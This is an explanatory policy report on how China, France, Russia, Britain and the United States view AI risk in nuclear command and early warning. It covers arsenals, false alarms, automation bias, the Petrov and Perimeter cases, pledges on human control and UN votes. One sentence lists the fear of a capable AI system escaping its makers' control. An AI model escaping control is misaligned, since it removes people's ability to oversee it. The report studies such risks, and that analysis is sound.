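# How the Five Permanent Members of the UN Security Council Differ in Their Perception of AI Risk

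## The five nuclear forces and where AI enters them

The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, which diplomats often call the P5, are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They are also the only countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states. All five are bringing artificial intelligence into their armed forces, and all say that people will keep control of nuclear weapons.

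The five governments do not all worry about the same things. A military planner might fear that AI will falsely report an attack, that it will help a rival find hidden missiles, that the rival will master it first, or that a very capable system will escape its makers' control. A state's perception of AI risk covers how it ranks these dangers and how much danger it will accept for a military gain. AI in nuclear forces gets much of the attention because a mistake there could kill millions of people.

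Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate, which is credible only if some weapons would survive an enemy's attack. Strategists call those weapons a second-strike force. A state that doubts its weapons would survive has incentives to fire early in a crisis and to build more weapons in peacetime. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan et al., 2025) defines strategic stability as the absence of both incentives.

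### The five arsenals

The warhead and launcher numbers below are estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda (2026), *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, of which Russia and the United States each have more than 1,000.

| State | Usable warheads | Delivery systems | Main basing | Early warning | First use | Who can order a launch |
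|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324 intercontinental missiles, 13 missile submarines, about 60 bombers, many shorter-range weapons | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines | Satellites and radars | Doctrine allows it | President |
| United States | 3,700 | 400 intercontinental missiles, 14 missile submarines, 65 bombers, about 200 shorter-range bombs | Silos, submarines | Satellites and radars | No pledge against it | President |
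| China | 620 | About 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 300 for intermediate-range missiles (a third of them nuclear), 6 missile submarines, 20 bombers | Silos, mobile launchers, some submarines | Satellites and radars, still in development | Pledge of no first use | Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping |
| France | 290 | 4 missile submarines, about 50 aircraft | Mostly submarines | No warning satellites of its own | No pledge against it | President |
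| United Kingdom | 225 | 4 missile submarines | Submarines only | Radar at Fylingdales, part of the US network | No pledge against it | Prime minister |

China's figure is the least settled. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 600 warheads in July, slightly below the SIPRI number, even though two of the same people produced both. For Russia, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) again gave about 4,400 in May. Nobody disputes that China's force is growing. According to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026), it has more than doubled since 2019, and the US Defense Department expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would still be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (SIPRI, 2026).

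The two European forces are small but also set to grow. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021 and stopped publishing its numbers. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced an increase in France's stockpile and said France would also stop disclosing its size.

No treaty now limits any of these forces. New START, the last agreement capping American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials said they would keep to the central limits for as long as the United States did. But the treaty had also required the two countries to exchange data about their forces, and outside analysts can no longer draw on that data. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents declared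 that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to the Korea Times article *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

For AI, how a state bases its weapons matters at least as much as how many it has. A silo is a fixed target at a known location, and the warheads on a single missile can threaten up to ten silos. A leader who depends on silos may therefore feel pressure to launch on warning, firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Russia and the United States hold nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that SIPRI counts as on high alert. A submarine on patrol is much harder to find, so its government can wait before firing. Britain always has at least one at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard.

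China used to store its warheads apart from its missiles, and SIPRI estimates that it still stores the vast majority this way. The US Defense Department believes this is changing. It says China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and is building an "early warning counterstrike" system, with satellites that can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China reaffirmed its no-first-use pledge in November 2025. Launching on warning would be consistent with that pledge if an enemy had already fired, but if the warning were false, China would break the pledge without knowing it.

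### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the name for the people, procedures and equipment that connect a nation's warning sensors to its leader and its leader to the weapons. The details are secret and vary by country, but a warning of missile attack follows roughly this path in a state with a full early-warning system:

1. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the incoming warheads later, once they rise above the horizon. Machine learning could help to tell a rocket plume from a fire or a reflection. Intelligence agencies could also use it well before any launch, to search images and intercepted signals for signs that an enemy is preparing one.
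2. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the attack is real. Russia and the United States look for confirmation from two independent types of sensor. AI could combine the readings and estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land.
3. Commanders brief the leader and present options, most of them written long in advance. This is where decision support comes in: software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides.
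4. The leader chooses, proves his or her identity with codes, and the order goes out over several channels. AI could route messages around damaged links or spot an intruder on the network.
5. Crews check that the order is genuine and launch. For targets that move, such as missile trucks, AI could keep the aim points up to date.

Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, objects in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* to treating the launch decision as a single dramatic moment. US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions. Three of them (managing the forces, planning and monitoring the situation) go on all the time and shape what a president sees long before the other two (decision-making and directing the forces) begin. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems.

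Many more systems sit just outside NC3 and feed into it, and Shanahan worries most about these. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, another office might build on the summary, and the president's advisers might never learn that AI had influenced the information they received. A rule that kept AI out of NC3 would not prevent this. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, likewise argues that the military effects of AI depend more on how organisations absorb it than on what any single model can do.

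Two governments could make the same promise about NC3 and mean different things by it, because definitions of the term vary. Su and colleagues note that Chinese usage refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, while the American definition covers a whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces.

### False alarms, missed attacks and the person in between

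An early-warning system can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real attack. With any given sensor, engineers trade one error against the other. If they set the alarm to trigger on fainter signals, it will detect more real launches, but sunlight, gas flares and faults will also set it off more often. The best argument for AI in early warning is that better software can reduce both errors at once.

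It does not remove the underlying problem that real attacks are extremely rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, while the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If the system gave a tenth as many false alarms, about 99 in 100 alarms would still be false. In a crisis an attack is more likely, so officers have better grounds to believe an alarm just when a false one would do the most harm.

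A state's forces partly determine which error it fears more. Su and colleagues argue that a government worried about losing its weapons to a stealthy strike has a motive to automate its warning systems faster and more widely, and that doing so can raise the risk of false alarms.

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot complete a given step without a person's action. (With a human "on the loop", the system can proceed alone while a person watches and may intervene.) A person in the loop may still lack the time, information or confidence to disagree with the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes disagreement less likely, and Shanahan expects it to be worst under the time pressure and stress of a nuclear crisis.

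AI could also destabilize deterrence without being used in any nuclear command system. If it let a state reliably track submarines or mobile launchers, the owner of those weapons could no longer count on a second strike. Shanahan points out that this would increase the incentive to strike first. Even a false belief that a rival could track these weapons might have some of the same effect.

### What counts as AI

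Experts give different answers on whether nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems already contain AI. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a 2023 study for the European Leadership Network think tank, Saltini says that AI techniques have been part of these systems since the Cold War. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3. Kristensen and Korda write in their 2026 SIPRI chapter that AI and machine learning now clearly contribute to many such systems.

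Much of the conflict comes from the word "AI". The Cold War techniques used rules written by programmers, such as raising an alarm if a signal is brighter than some level and moves in a certain way. Engineers can read such rules and test them one by one. The rules work well in situations their writers foresaw and badly in others.

With machine learning, engineers instead show a program many examples and let it adjust its internal numbers until it sorts the examples correctly. It can pick out patterns that nobody could write down as rules. Deep learning, the most powerful type, uses so many of these numbers that even its designers struggle to explain a particular result. The program also depends on its examples, and there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from.

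Large language models are deep learning systems trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. They can summarise intelligence, answer questions and draft options, so they are candidates for supporting decisions rather than interpreting radar data. Saltini judged them too unreliable and opaque for critical nuclear functions. The models have become much more capable since 2023, but there are still few real crises to test them on.

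These distinctions make the three statements easier to reconcile. Kristensen and Korda assume that today's AI mostly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it is not used for launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. Shanahan may not count such supporting work as direct integration. But his claim about intentions looks too strong, because his own article quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling the Senate that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making". The reassuring part of the SIPRI account, that AI stays out of launch authority, targeting and crisis advice, is an assumption, since every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret.

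### Two Soviet cases: Petrov and Perimeter

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile at the Soviet Union, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. In later interviews he said that a real American attack would surely have involved far more than five missiles, that ground radars had confirmed nothing, and that he did not much trust the new system. Investigators later blamed the error on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

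Petrov had no authority to launch anything, though people often tell this as the story of a man who refused to start a nuclear war. Nobody can know what his superiors would have done with a different report. He compared the machine's output with information it lacked, which was how a real attack would probably look. Su and colleagues cite the incident as an example of the danger of relying on immature, partly automated warning systems. It is weaker evidence about modern AI, because Oko used nothing like machine learning. It is also a single case, and an officer with more faith in the satellites might have passed the warning on.

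Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, grew out of the opposite fear, that a real attack would kill the Soviet leaders before they could order retaliation. It entered service in 1985. The American analyst Bruce Blair brought it to public attention in 1993, and David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes it in detail. In these accounts, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the military leadership, launch authority would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

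Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, could not start a war alone. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and decided against it. The system arguably made the world safer, because a leader unsure about a warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. But it left the decision to retaliate to a few junior officers who were cut off from everyone and had little information beyond what the system gave them.

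In 2011 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it, but did not explain how. Russia has not published what sensors Perimeter uses, what conditions would trigger it, how often it is switched on, or whether a human crew still makes the final choice. There is also no public evidence on whether it contains any machine learning, so no one outside the Russian government can show that Russia has an AI system able to launch its missiles.

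### How to tell what a state fears

Because of this secrecy, researchers have to infer perceptions from sources that are each biased in a different way. Governments write official texts to reassure allies and embarrass rivals as well as to state what they believe. At the United Nations, a state may vote against a resolution whose view of AI it shares because of other disputes. Strategists write more freely, but they do not make policy, and in China and Russia they work under political limits on what they can publish. Expert dialogues attract people who already favour talking, and the hosts usually write the summary. Saltini's study, which received US State Department funding, used both kinds of evidence, through reviews of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature and two workshops. Surveys record how the public or a sample of specialists responds to a particular wording, which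 may have little to do with what a leader would do in a crisis. Weapons programmes are harder to fake because they cost so much money, but a state may build a system it considers dangerous because it is more afraid of a rival being the only one to have it. An inference is more reliable when several of these sources support it, especially if they would normally err in different directions.

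## What governments say in doctrine and pledges

All five governments have stated in writing that people will control their nuclear weapons, but their promises differ in scope. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, collects the wording in a factsheet, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. When it last reviewed the factsheet, in July 2026, the group described a "broad but loose consensus" with no agreed definitions, and knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) traces how the Chinese and American texts have changed over time. The table sets out the main statements.

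| State | Text and date | Key wording | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK, US | Joint working paper, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" for actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Information before a nuclear decision, and the steps that carry it out | Which actions are critical |
| US | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same actions | As above, plus decisions to end nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
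| US | Defence authorisation act, section 1638, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out the order | Information that reaches the president |
| US | National report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and execution | What the human must do |
| UK | Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Political authority over the weapons | Warning, planning and communications |
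| France | National report for the 2026 treaty conference | Refers back to the 2022 joint paper | As in the joint paper | Any separate French wording |
| China | UN position paper, December 2021 | "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" | Weapons with military AI | Which weapons are relevant |
| China | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | A "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI | Research, development and use | Any particular weapon or limit |
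| China, US | Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision itself | Information and execution |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons with military AI | Whether nuclear weapons are included |
| Russia | Nuclear doctrine, November 2024 | The president decides on nuclear use | Legal authority | AI |
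| Russia | Reply to UN resolution 79/239 of December 2024 | Human control is "an important constraint" | Weapons and equipment with AI | How much control is enough |
| Russia | National report for the 2026 treaty conference | "decisive human involvement and judgment" | "the field of nuclear weapons" | Which steps need a person |

### The Western formula: informing and executing

The three Western states, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, have made the widest promise. They promised to keep human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This was one of nine ways to reduce nuclear risk listed in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), their working paper for the 2022 Review Conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

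"Executing" covers what happens after a leader decides, such as sending the order, checking it and firing. "Informing" covers what comes before the decision, which can include the sensors, the warning centre and the briefing. None of the Chinese or Russian texts in the table has an equivalent.

The joint paper never mentions AI. The three governments described the practice as long-standing policy, and their wording would apply equally to a Cold War computer, so they cannot avoid the promise by arguing that a given program is not AI. They could still dispute which actions are "critical". A government might count a satellite alarm as critical but treat an intelligence summary that a language model wrote a week earlier as routine. Su and colleagues found that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight.

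In October 2022 the Biden administration repeated the formula in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the main public statement of American nuclear policy. The formula appears at the end of a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches, in which the administration also denied that American land-based missiles are on "hair trigger" alert and expressed high confidence in its sensors. The administration added that US forces could absorb a first attack and so did not depend on firing before the warheads landed. The promise to keep a human in the loop was thus one of several assurances that the United States would not start a nuclear war by mistake. It does not cover other dangers, such as a rival using AI to find American submarines.

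Congress later adopted a narrower statement in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. It declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions, but did not mention informing those decisions. In 2023, members of both houses had proposed a stronger bill that would have banned spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". It did not become law.

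The second Trump administration reaffirmed the 2022 promise in May 2026, in its national report on the treaty. Its position had been unclear for more than a year. It published no nuclear posture review in 2025, and in February 2026 Saalman could say only that nobody had explicitly overturned the old one. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, had however repeated the 2022 sentence to the Senate in March 2025 and said AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". In the same testimony he asked for data scientists and saw opportunities for adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture". The May 2026 version of the promise leaves out the phrase "all actions critical to". That might widen the promise to cover all the information a president receives, or it might just be tidier drafting.

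The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a different emphasis. Much of it is about keeping the United States ahead of its competitors, and where it mentions nuclear danger, the concern is that AI might help someone develop a weapon. Together, the plan and the treaty report suggest that the government accepts a fixed rule for the launch decision but is reluctant to accept limits elsewhere. This is an inference from the emphasis of two documents that had different purposes.

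### Control for nuclear weapons, judgement for the rest

American officials use a different vocabulary for conventional weapons. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which took effect in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, a former defence official who worked on the directive, has explained that its drafters deliberately left out the word "loop". He thinks the word falsely implies that a person supervises a weapon continuously from launch to impact.

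A State Department advisory board raised a similar objection to "human control" in October 2023. It gave the example of precision-guided munitions, which people launch but which often steer themselves to the target. If control meant supervision until impact, ordinary weapons that armies have used for decades would not meet the requirement.

The objection is reasonable for a guided bomb, but Saalman points out that it creates a problem for bombers and missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. The same navigation software in the same aircraft could fall under "human judgement" on one mission and "human control" on the next, and an adversary watching the aircraft take off would not know which standard applied.

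### Britain's and France's own words

In its Defence AI Strategy, published in June 2022, shortly before the joint paper, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and urged other nuclear states to do the same. The word "political" points to the prime minister's authority rather than to the officers and machines that supply warning of an attack. The pledge does not rule out the use of AI in nuclear systems.

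The British Ministry of Defence defines AI broadly, as "a family of general-purpose technologies" that let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence (quoted in European Leadership Network, 2023). Machine learning is the leading example but not the only one, so the promise would probably also cover some older, rule-based software.

France has relied on the shared wording. In its national report for the 2026 Review Conference, it noted the 2022 commitment under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision to use them. The Arms Control Association lists no separate French wording. France may be content with the joint text, or it may prefer to say as little as possible about how its nuclear command works.

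### China: from weapons to the nuclear decision and back

China first addressed weapons in general, in a position paper it submitted to a UN conference on conventional weapons in December 2021. It argued that "relevant weapon systems" had to be under human control and that people had to be able to suspend them at any time. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with military AI. Neither document specified which weapons should be under human control.

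China became more specific in November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the agreement in their own accounts of the meeting, which followed official talks on AI in May. The agreement covers only the decision itself, while the Western formula also covers the information behind the decision and how the order reaches the crews.

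A year later China went back to the broader phrase. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The official English translation introduces a new term, "human primacy". Saalman takes the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift again.

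On a more generous reading, "all relevant weapons systems" could include nuclear ones, which would make the promise wider than the one Xi made with Biden. China was also writing about military AI as a whole, and Biden had left office. But this was a white paper on arms control with a passage on China's nuclear policy, and its drafters could have reused the nuclear sentence from the 2024 statement. They probably left it out deliberately, though nothing they published explains why.

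China's phrase about unauthorised actions covers a weapon that acts without orders. The American, British and French word "informing" can also cover a leader who gives an authorised order based on bad data. China has growing reason to worry about that too, since the same white paper lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is building.

### Russia: a late promise, and what is missing from it

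President Vladimir Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine in November 2024. According to Ban Monitor's *Russian Federation*, the doctrine widened the range of events that might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. It reserves the decision to the president. Its list of military developments that Russia regards as dangerous includes missile defences, precision weapons and attack drones, but not AI.

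Two of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's nuclear doctrine depend directly on warning data. Russia might use nuclear weapons if it received reliable information that ballistic missiles had been launched against it or its allies, or that a mass of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones had taken off and was crossing its border. The doctrine does not specify who or what would judge whether the information was reliable.

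Russia has written about AI mainly in UN settings. In its reply to General Assembly resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain, it called human control an important constraint and placed responsibility for using force on the human decision-maker. But it opposed writing the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements. It also rejected terms such as "predictability" and "explainability", arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

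Russia is right that the definitions are missing, as Su and colleagues and the Arms Control Association also found. But its solution would leave each government to decide whether its own controls were good enough.

Russia made its first known promise specifically about human control of nuclear weapons in spring 2026, in its national report for the Review Conference. The common claim that it has never made one is out of date. In English translation, the report says Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict control by its highest military and political leaders. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), an American commentary on the report, welcomes the statement and reports no known Russian precedent.

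The Russian passage refers only to "technological progress" and does not mention AI by name, although "decisive" is a strong word and "the field of nuclear weapons" is broad. It also does not identify any step, from sensor to launch, at which a person must act. The promise is especially hard to apply to Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for retaliating after the leadership has been killed or cut off, because the highest leaders could not exercise strict control in that situation. Russia has not said how the promise would apply there.

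Russia did not offer to discuss such details either. In the same report, it declined to work on risk-reduction measures through the group of five nuclear-weapon states and warned that more transparency could increase risks.

### The Shenzhen talks of November 2026

The most recent American and Chinese statements came from a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on CNBC the next day that the two had reached an agreement on military AI. He used the term "SI", for "super intelligence", which the White House said the two leaders had agreed in September to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

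Bessent described the agreement's scope in different ways in a single interview, quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026). He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he spoke of launching a "major military operation".

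A rule for any military decision could apply to a drone choosing its target or a defensive gun shooting down a missile. It would go far beyond the Biden-Xi statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, and would be hard to reconcile with Directive 3000.09, which allows the Pentagon to field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. A rule only for launching major operations would change little, because generals and political leaders already make those decisions. Bessent's repeated use of "major" makes this narrower version more likely.

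Xi made a more general appeal for both governments to address the security risks of AI and keep people in control of it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had used similar language in Washington in September. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, reported that China's account of those talks also proposed joint work to prevent the misuse of AI. In both cases, Xi spoke about AI as a whole and did not single out weapons.

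Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

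The Biden-Xi statement is only one sentence long, but it is better evidence than the account of Shenzhen because both governments published it. The Shenzhen account comes from one American official, who does not run the armed forces and was describing an achievement of his president's trip. The leaders may well have agreed on something there. But without a text, neither government can hold the other to it, and outsiders cannot tell whether it goes beyond what Xi had already accepted in 2024.

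### Why similar words cover different things

A hypothetical case shows how much the promises differ. Suppose a program combines satellite and radar readings and reports that missiles are almost certainly on the way. Nobody has time to check the raw data. The leader reads the report and orders retaliation, and human crews carry out the order.

This would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement because a person made the decision, section 1638 because people carried it out, and the British strategy because the elected leader remained in charge. Russia could argue that human judgement had been decisive. Only the Western formula of "informing and executing" gives a critic substantial grounds to object, since the program's report was plainly critical to informing the decision. Even then, a government might answer that an officer had looked at the screen and pressed "confirm". None of these texts requires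 that a person have a minimum time to think or access to the original sensor readings.

A promise about the launch order does not guarantee that the warning data is accurate, so a false alarm could lead to a nuclear attack even if every government involved kept its promise.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify what a person must do before an early-warning computer's output goes to the next office. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, concerned weapons that need a human operator to select targets and authorise attacks on them. That definition is clear enough for a missile launcher, but it gives no guidance for an early-warning computer, which does not carry out attacks.

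The United States and China define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently, which adds to the problem. The American definition includes gathering warning information, while Su and colleagues describe Chinese usage as mostly limited to command software. Their account comes from a 2024 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, rather than from an official Chinese definition, so it may miss distinctions that Chinese planners make in private.

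According to Saalman's summary of the same study, orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission in Beijing to the launch units. Information from radars and satellites, however, is thought to pass through the command posts of regional military theatres, where staff collect and analyse it. A rule that covers only the command software might therefore protect the transmission of orders but not of warnings.

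If China and the United States agreed to keep a human in the loop throughout nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), American officials could believe that the agreement covered the processing of satellite images, while Chinese officials believed in good faith that it did not. Each side might later discover what the other was doing and conclude that the other had cheated.

This is a practical problem because so much diplomacy has focused on that phrase. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons still centre on keeping a human in the loop in NC3. Saltini found that all five states support the idea, but that it is unclear how far their interpretations overlap. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For early warning, one such safeguard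 might be a rule that a person must compare readings from two independent sensors before an alarm goes further.

### Declarations have audiences

American officials explained in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* that their public nuclear policy takes account of "assessed adversary perceptions" and the views of allies. A year earlier, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended publicly affirming that only people can authorise nuclear use and seeking the same commitment from China and Russia, so the American promise was partly a way to get other countries to make it too.

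The joint Western paper also had a target, Russia. In its first paragraph, France, the United Kingdom and the United States condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". They repeated the criticism in the accompanying ministerial statement, which the UK government published. Promising human control in a list of "responsible practices" helped them draw a contrast with Russia. The promise may also have been sincere, but the paper alone cannot show whether it was.

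Russia's 2026 promise, a general statement about human judgement, also allowed it to answer some criticism without accepting other countries' terms. At the time, Brazil, the Non-Aligned Movement and the New Agenda Coalition were asking for language on this subject at the Review Conference, according to *Messages from Moscow*. A few months earlier, Russia and the other nuclear-weapon states had opposed a General Assembly resolution on it.

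A government can easily affirm human control, since none of the five wants to be seen handing nuclear weapons to a machine. Refusals and changes of wording are better evidence of its views. When Russia objects to "meaningful human control", or China drops a sentence on nuclear weapons that it accepted a year before, each gives up some goodwill to keep its options open. The motive is unclear from these choices alone. A government might plan to automate more of its nuclear forces, fear that a rival would exploit a precise promise, or not want to discuss its command system at all.

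## How the five vote and what they sign

A government can choose its words when it promises human control in its own documents, but at the United Nations it has to take a public position on text written by others. The five states' record on military AI since 2023 looks alarming at first sight. Four of them voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, and China abstained.

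The UN General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice. Its First Committee, where every member state has a seat, votes in October and November, and the full Assembly votes a few weeks later. The resolutions are not binding. Delegations may ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph and may explain their votes in a short speech. These paragraph votes and speeches often reveal more than the vote totals.

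| Text | China | France | Russia | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague summit, February 2023 | Accounts differ | Endorsed | Not invited | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led Political Declaration, November 2023 | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint, Seoul summit, September 2024 | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
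| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Abstained | No | No | No | No |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No (yes in 2024) |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Abstained | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Declaration, A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed |

The "yes" entries for 2025 are safe inferences. The meeting summary, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, lists only the states that opposed these two texts or abstained. China, France and Britain voted on other texts at the same meeting, so they were present.

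### What the Assembly asked for in resolution 80/23

Mexico drafted the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel and North Korea.

The full text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution in which the Assembly acts rather than gives its reasons:

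1. The Assembly "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons no longer exist.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control. The policies should also rule out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. States should tell other countries how they carry out the policies, but voluntarily and without harming national security.
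3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament forums.
4. It puts the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

The draft would not ban AI from nuclear command, and it includes no inspections or deadline. Mexico told the committee when presenting the draft on 30 October that it would cost nothing and create no new process, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

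The demand in the first paragraph is also close to what France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised in their joint paper of 2022. In the preamble, drafted by Mexico, the Assembly noted the French and British commitment and the narrower sentence that Xi and Biden had agreed on in Lima. It urged other states to make similar declarations. France and Britain voted against the resolution even though it cited their own commitment.

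The Western promise is narrower than the Assembly's demand. It concerns "actions critical to" a nuclear decision, while the Assembly demanded control and oversight of the whole command system. Read literally, that might include software that reroutes messages around a damaged cable, and nobody would want an officer to approve each rerouting. A government could reasonably object to this, but the three Western states did not do so in their public explanation.

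### The reasons they gave

France spoke for all three Western states in the committee on 31 October, straight after the vote there, which the supporters won by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. (The date needs a word, because Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, puts the vote on 6 November. The UN's own roll call has 31 October, which is also the date on the French speech.)

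France's speech, *Explanation of vote* (2025), covers nine drafts and gives this one three sentences. It says the three governments could not support the resolution because it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and that they stood by their existing promise of human control.

In those sentences, the three complain about balance without disputing the danger. The complaint has some basis. Mexico's text mentions benefits only for verifying disarmament and reducing nuclear risk. It omits better early warning and more secure communications, the uses a nuclear-armed government would have in mind. The three did not name the benefits they wanted to see, so it is hard to tell whether a sentence or two about them would have changed their votes.

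Other governments made the same criticism but voted differently. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted yes, though it thought the text could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war and found it vague about what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular. In these two cases, a concern about balance led to an abstention at most, so something more must have pushed France, Britain and the United States to vote no.

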